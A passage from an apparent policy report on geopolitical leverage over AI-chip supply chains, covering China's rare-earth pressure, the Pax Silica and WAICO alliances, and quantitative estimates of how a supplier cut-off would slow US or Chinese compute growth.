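### How China pressed Washington with rare earths

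China met all three conditions in 2025. In April it answered new American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May. The United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. In the summer it lifted those restrictions as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies.

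The dispute resumed in September, when the Commerce Department extended its controls to companies at least half-owned by Chinese companies on its restricted lists. In October China announced much wider rare-earth rules, including one modelled on the foreign direct product rule. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but within three weeks the two leaders reached a deal. China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States cut a tariff and, as amuseonx also notes, suspended its new ownership rule for the same period.

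China's rare earths and the Netherlands' lithography machines are both hard to replace, but the Netherlands would lose far more than China by stopping its exports. Rare earths bring in a very small share of China's export earnings, while ASML is the most valuable company in the Netherlands. China also had no American alliance to lose, and it could hurt American farmers and exporters with its own tariffs.

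Speed helped China as well. Factories use up magnets continuously, so a shortage could stop production within weeks, whereas chipmakers can keep using the lithography machines they already have. Finding other sources takes much longer. The Stimson Center notes that Japan has spent 15 years trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. China has the same advantage in many other materials. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* cites International Energy Agency data showing that China leads the refining of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent.

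Beijing also demanded things Washington could grant without giving up too much, namely lower tariffs and the suspension of a recent rule, and both sides could reverse their concessions later. China did not force the United States to abandon its controls on the best AI chips or to limit American AI development. Washington later let Nvidia sell its older H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, but it is unclear how much pressure over rare earths contributed to that decision.

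Of the chokepoint states, Japan is in the position most like China's, because the chip materials it supplies are cheap and production can't continue for long without them. But Japan has an alliance with the United States to protect, and a Japanese embargo would first hit factories in Taiwan and South Korea. China's success shows that a supplier can press Washington successfully, but it is little evidence of whether a country that depends on American protection would try.

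### Pax Silica and WAICO

Existing international groups offer some evidence of what these governments want. On 12 December 2025 Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore joined the United States in founding Pax Silica, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The group aims to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other goods for AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates soon joined, followed by the Netherlands, India, Sweden and others. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Germany, Norway and the EU, but not Taiwan, France or Canada. By November the group had 26 signatories.

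Taiwan had not signed Pax Silica by May 2026, but in January it issued a joint statement with the United States supporting the declaration's principles. All four chokepoint states have therefore endorsed American leadership on the supply chain in some form. These endorsements place few legal limits on them. The Standard describes Pax Silica as a non-binding political declaration, and CEPA, a think tank in Washington, criticised its early commitments as vague.

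The benefits of signing are also modest. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* says that signatories get help buying American AI products, but that their companies appear ineligible to join the groups that export American AI. CEPA quotes a criticism that Washington asks partners to coordinate their export controls while allowing Nvidia to sell chips to China. Governments probably join more for good relations with the United States than for anything the declaration promises.

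None of the four chokepoint states has joined China's WAICO, though any sovereign state may. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Pakistan and South Africa. China offers training and cooperation to developing countries that join. The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026) notes that WAICO "binds no one". Daily Sabah reports that it has no budget mechanism and no binding standards that would replace members' own laws, and that some founders' parliaments have not yet approved membership.

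WAICO gives chokepoint states little protection in a dispute with the United States. It cannot replace American weapons or customers, and joining would bring members closer to China, the country Japan and Taiwan fear most. Malaysia and Indonesia have more reason to belong, but they mainly host data centres or supply minerals. A WAICO member that restricted American-owned data centres could also lose access to the American chips those sites need.

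The United States has warned governments against engaging in both Pax Silica and rival AI initiatives. The State Department drafted a letter against rival initiatives for 35 partner countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. In October the department made the warning public, saying that trusted Pax Silica partners could not substantively engage in "initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

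Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and had apparently kept both memberships as of late November, despite the American warning. It has minerals, cheap electricity, an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, and growing Chinese investment. Australia and Singapore also agreed to cooperate with China on AI within days of signing a new Pax Silica declaration. Washington evidently tolerates some independence. But cooperation with China on healthcare or safety harms the United States much less than a threat to its chip supply would, so Washington may not tolerate suppliers that support an AI agency against it.

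### Could Washington divide the suppliers?

The United States would have good opportunities to win the suppliers over separately because each needs a different thing from it. It could offer Taiwan weapons, South Korea reliable licences for its factories in China, Japan lower car tariffs, and the Netherlands more say over ASML's exports. Each offer would probably be a smaller concession than meeting the whole group's demands.

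The MATCH Act shows how this could work in law. Under both House texts, once a supplier country adopts matching controls, the United States may lift its controls on that country's exports while keeping them for other countries. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has materially weakened its own controls. A government that settled early would therefore regain control over its exporters while other governments continued to resist.

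Competition between companies gives governments another reason to settle. If South Korea restricted memory exports, Micron would gain customers. Tokyo Electron would worry about losing business to American toolmakers. Members could reduce this problem by sharing the losses, much as the fur seal convention gave sealskins to states that stopped hunting at sea. But TSMC's American sales are so large that compensating for their loss would cost far more than the convention's payments did.

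The European Union could help keep the Netherlands in a coalition. On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls and not have them imposed. France and Ireland also backed the Netherlands (UA.News, *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*).

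The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, also allows it to restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to influence a European government's decisions. A qualified majority of member states can approve its use, so the United States could not block it by persuading only one or two small members. But the instrument does not let the EU order the Netherlands to refuse an export licence, and it does not protect Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

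European unity has so far consisted mostly of statements. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that ministers agreed a joint response would be important if the US bill on exports to China passed, but did not decide what it would be. France would not rush to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill, and a Polish deputy minister urged cooperation with Washington on China. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The ministers were also defending European companies' freedom to sell, and supporting an embargo would require them to accept lost sales.

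### The best reply from supporters of pooled pressure

Supporters of pooled leverage can fairly reply that nobody has tried it. guywj argues that several suppliers together would have more ways to withstand American escalation than the Netherlands had alone, though Washington might still force them to give in one at a time. The Dutch talks can't disprove this, since no other government offered to join the Netherlands in withholding anything from the United States.

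The coalition might also survive several defections, because each supplier makes something that chips need. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four states independently has a 50 percent chance of resisting American pressure. The chance that all four would hold out is about 6 percent, but the chance that at least one would is about 94 percent. The threat would remain if a state that held out made something irreplaceable.

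But the last state still resisting would face all the American retaliation, so its chance of holding out would fall as the others gave in. The true probability would therefore be lower than 94 percent.

The coalition would also benefit from the damage the United States would do to itself by retaliating against the supply chain. If it withheld light sources from ASML, TSMC would eventually have fewer machines for making Nvidia's chips. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, far more than when the Dutch talks began, so an interruption would cost them more than it would have then. China's rare-earth controls showed that Washington will make concessions when production is at risk.

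The coalition might only have to make a new American restriction seem more trouble than it was worth, not win a long trade war. Before a crisis, supporters could coordinate their export laws and agree to compensate one another.

These arguments make pooled pressure more promising than the Dutch experience alone suggests. The case for it is weakest on military protection. The United States could threaten to reduce its protection of the other suppliers without directly interrupting the supply of chips, and they could not quickly replace that protection, even together. A threat by the suppliers would therefore be believable only if its aim mattered a great deal to them but not enough to Washington for it to put the alliances at risk.

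### Which demands could succeed

The United States would have reason to give in if

*c* < *pL*,

where *c* is what the demand would cost it, *p* is the chance that the suppliers would carry out their threat, and *L* is what it would lose if they did. If a cut-off would cost 100 and Washington thought it had a 10 percent chance of happening, it would have reason to accept any demand that cost less than 10. Because allies have so much to lose, *p* is probably low. They need to ask for things that cost the United States little.

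**Access to American models** is the most plausible demand, since Washington usually gives up little by granting it. The US government ended its June 2026 restrictions within three weeks, without any public threat from chip suppliers. A coalition might persuade it to promise to give notice before restricting access again and to exempt hospitals, governments and safety testers. Voters and businesses in the supplier countries would benefit, which would make the coalition's threat more believable. Washington would probably still keep the right to withhold a model it considered dangerous.

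Inspection would be harder to secure. The suppliers could do part of it themselves by requiring buyers to register their chips as a condition of their licences, unless Washington forbade American companies to comply.

Admitting foreign inspectors to American data centres would be a much larger concession, because they might learn military or commercial secrets. The Trump administration also opposes global oversight of AI on principle. The coalition would have a better chance if it asked for audits by an American body that shared limited results with the agency. Such audits would be weaker than full inspection, but they could restore some of the information the agency lost when the United States left.

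**A limit on American training** is the least plausible demand. The main harm the suppliers could threaten is slower growth in American compute, but a strict limit would also slow American AI development, so giving in would spare the United States little of the loss it feared. It might even prefer the embargo, because it could keep using its existing chips without restriction while it built more factories at home.

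The suppliers' interests also conflict with a limit. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix earn more when American companies build larger data centres, so their governments would risk American retaliation to support a rule that would reduce their own exports. The governments might accept this if they feared an AI catastrophe enough, but they would then have to convince voters and companies as well as Washington.

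The chokepoint states could contribute more if the United States already wanted a limit and hesitated only because other countries might ignore it. They could then refuse chips and equipment to any country that did not accept the limit, and Washington would help them instead of opposing them.

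## How far a chip cut-off slows a leading state

If the chokepoint states agreed to stop supplying the United States, American compute would stop growing but would not shrink. The damage would therefore depend on how fast compute grew elsewhere.

### An idealised cut-off

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at nearly the same rate. So suppose that world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that the United States holds 72 percent of it on the day it leaves, and that the remaining members, including China, install all new chips after that.

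If world compute is 1 at the exit, it is 2.5^*t* after *t* years. The United States still has 0.72 and the members have the rest. They draw level when

2.5^*t* − 0.72 = 0.72, or 2.5^*t* = 1.44.

Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln 1.44 / ln 2.5 = 0.40 years, or just under five months. After a year the American share is 0.72/2.5, about 29 percent, and after two years it is about 12 percent. The other members could match the United States without China in less than six months if they installed all the new chips and China's stock stayed where it was.

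After a cut-off, the United States would still have the chips it already held, which in early 2026 amounted to nearly 11 million H100-equivalents. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of the American chips, running at half their peak rate, could repeat that run in about 11 days. A cut-off would therefore not stop a dangerous training run that American laboratories could already carry out.

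### How real conditions move the date

The members start 44 percentage points behind. Let *s* be any American stockpile of uninstalled chips, measured as a share of world compute at the exit. Let *u* be the share of new chips that the United States still obtains, and *b* the share that the members install. For the two sides to be level, the world must add new compute equal to

*x* = (0.44 + *s*) / (*b* − *u*)

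times the original stock. That takes ln(1 + *x*) / ln 2.5 years. If *u* is as large as *b*, the members never catch up.

At first, American factories would contribute little to *u*, because chips made in Arizona still need packaging in Taiwan and memory that comes mostly from South Korea. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks how Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete for TSMC's advanced wafers, its packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States could build factories for all three, but this would take several years. If those factories eventually met 40 percent of American demand, the Trump administration's target for advanced chips, and that demand was still 72 percent of the world total, they would supply about 29 percent of the world's new chips. The members would then need nine months to draw level.

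American companies could also buy ahead, especially if the treaty required a year's notice. Chinese companies did this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that they stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so buying ahead put off the shortage by up to two years.

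The United States would find it harder to stockpile chips, because its needs are much larger and its companies are already short of compute. Amazon says it will not have enough to meet demand this year or next, according to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. If the United States stockpiled six months' worth of its normal purchases, the members would need eight months to catch up instead of five. The delay is only three months because the members would meanwhile receive all the new chips. American companies might instead outbid everyone else during the notice year and install the chips at once. If they took 90 percent of that year's supply, the United States would leave with 83 percent of world compute, and the members would need between six and seven months to catch up.

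The members would have more trouble finding power and buildings. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, uses about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. At early-2026 levels, the members would need 6.6 million H100-equivalents to close the gap, or more than nine such sites in five months. The fastest frontier data centre so far took four months to build. Installing a full year's supply would require 32 sites and cost more than $1.1 trillion. Newer chips would reduce the power needed somewhat. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months, while their power needs doubled every year.

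If the members could install only half of the new chips, they would catch up with the United States after eight months. If they installed only the 28 percent they would have bought anyway, they would need about a year, provided their compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year while American compute did not grow. But growth might slow everywhere, because American customers pay for much of the chip industry's expansion. If world compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the members would need 11 months.

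The most damaging American reply would be to withhold chip designs. Washington could bar Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from supplying the members, which would leave Huawei as their main designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, the members would need seven and a half years to add 6.6 million. Huawei could make more if South Korea sold it memory, but Taiwanese factories would lose most of their AI orders while other companies developed new designs.

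| Change to the idealised case | Members draw level after | American share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 29% |
| American factories supply 10% of new chips | 6 months | 35% |
| American factories supply 29% of new chips | 9 months | 46% |
| The United States has a six-month stockpile | 8 months | 39% |
| Members install half of the new chips | 8 months | 41% |
| Members install 28% of the new chips | 12 months | 51% |
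| World compute grows 1.5-fold a year | 11 months | 48% |
| Three-month stockpile, 10% from American factories, and members install half | 12 months | 51% |
| Members have only Huawei's 2026 output | 7.5 years | 68% |

Most of these changes delay the date by a few months. Losing American designs delays it by years, because neither side would get many new chips and their shares of compute would hardly change. An agency trying to enforce a compute cap might accept that result, since the world's compute would almost stop growing, but one that wanted its members to overtake the United States would have failed.

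### What the controls did to China's chip supply

The closest real-world test of a chip cut-off is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, which began in earnest in October 2022. Chinese companies have since obtained compute by buying chips legally, smuggling them, renting them abroad and producing them domestically.

Nvidia kept part of its Chinese business by designing weaker chips that export rules still allowed. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Almost half came from the H20, which had only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power but ran trained models very well. When the United States later approved sales of the H200, China in effect blocked imports to help its own chipmakers.

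Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. About half of these came from a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Adjusting for undetected smuggling and doubtful allegations brought the total to about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each sold, and gave about 700,000.

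Combining the two gives Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's middle guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators find a quarter of all smuggling.

Enforcement can reduce smuggling considerably. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours.

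Renting chips abroad avoided the need to move them. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to use about 300 servers they had rented there. They carried their training data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. But after a cut-off, a state can lose rented chips in a day, while it keeps those it has bought or smuggled. The Institute for Progress counts about 1 million rented H100-equivalents in China's total of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews.

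The American rule of November 2026 is meant to exploit this weakness. Some data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the rule will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that it stops. Stopping half would therefore delay China's frontier compute by five or six months, though it would probably set back the quality of China's models by less. The rule exempts chips used only to recommend content, so a company could claim that exemption and train other models on those chips.

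The first effects of the new restrictions are hard to judge. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until 2027. But the model was already late a week after the restrictions took effect, so they probably do not explain the whole delay. VOA quotes a person familiar with Moonshot as saying that the company's major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if it lost all its foreign compute.

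Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller laboratories have little in reserve. Middlemen may also find new places to rent computing power, such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

Huawei has not come close to making up for the chips China can't buy. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Most of the others will use slower memory or stockpiled foreign memory. Nvidia will provide about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, 26 times as much compute as Huawei. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

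CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, independently estimated that Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. But according to Mint, the bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028. Both forecasts can be right if China buys far fewer foreign chips and its total supply stays small.

The controls have held China back relative to other countries, but its compute has still grown. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected it to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, China's share would fall by about a third.

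### Why China is only months behind

American laboratories' lead in models is much smaller than their lead in chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, but the institute estimates the actual lead at six and a half months. Epoch AI estimates that the lead has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

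The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger model's answers and can learn skills that the stronger one acquired through expensive trial and error. DeepSeek, for example, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

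The institute's figures also allow a rough conversion between chips and time. A 16-fold chip advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about three and a quarter months. Distillation recovers six and a half months, which is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips.

These estimates rest on little direct evidence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that following the United States is probably worth more than six and a half months to China. Chinese laboratories can also copy methods that American ones have already proven, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months later. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites industrial espionage as another way they benefit. Moonshot, however, attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denies that distillation was responsible.

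When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had shown it could close the gap quickly, even if American laboratories pulled ahead again. But K3's strong results do not show how much it depended on American models. Reaching the frontier is also not China's only aim. Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee that China's AI industry was more focused on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, partly because it lacked compute and capital.

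Better evidence may come soon, because American companies are trying to stop distillation just as renting becomes harder. Anthropic says early results suggest its measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. But resellers still give Chinese customers access to these models. Customers can also see what a coding model does when it edits files or runs tests on their computers, so a rival can learn from its actions without seeing its reasoning. If the defences work and Chinese laboratories fall much further behind, the institute's explanation will look stronger.

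### What carries over to the United States

If suppliers cut off American laboratories, distillation could not make up for the missing chips, because the laboratories would have no stronger model to copy, at least until a laboratory in a member state overtook them. The estimate of 13 months for a 16-fold difference is therefore a better guide to the American case than China's actual lag. By that estimate, missing a year of 2.5-fold growth, or about 1.3 doublings, would leave American laboratories about four months behind where they would otherwise have been.

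The United States could delay the effects of a cut-off by moving chips from other uses to frontier laboratories. If these laboratories use half of America's compute, giving them the other half would double their supply and make up for about nine months without new chips. That is an extreme case, because search engines, advertising systems and business customers would lose the chips they depend on. But even a partial shift would give the country time to negotiate or expand its chip factories.

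The members would also find it easier to match the United States in chips than in models. Almost all the laboratories outside the United States that could use that much compute for frontier training are Chinese. If China remained a member, it would probably gain most from the cut-off, and Japan and Taiwan would not welcome that. The members' laboratories could distil American models in the meantime, but only while the US government allowed access to them.

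Smuggling would help the United States much less than it has helped China. At the level of early 2026, American companies would normally add about 16 million H100-equivalents in the following year. Epoch's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is about 4 percent of that. Replacing the lost supply would take smuggling on a far larger scale, although many suppliers would be eager to sell to their former best customers.

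American industry also has leading-edge factories and chip designers, so it would be much better placed than China's to replace the missing supply. A cut-off would probably have the most effect in the first few years, before new packaging and memory plants were ready.

### A cut-off of China

If China left instead, the members could withhold fewer AI chips, because the United States already blocks most sales of the best ones. They could still crack down on smuggling and stop renting chips to China. Ending all rentals would immediately cut off about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents China has access to. Chinese laboratories could make up for some of the loss as long as they could still distil American models.

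The members could also restrict ordinary chips, which go into cars, phones and machinery. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the two countries' supply chains, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The estimate covers all semiconductors, so it can't be used to predict how far Chinese AI laboratories would fall behind, but it suggests that a broad chip embargo would hurt China's economy more than America's. Such an embargo would also hurt companies and consumers in the member states, because China builds much of the world's electronics.
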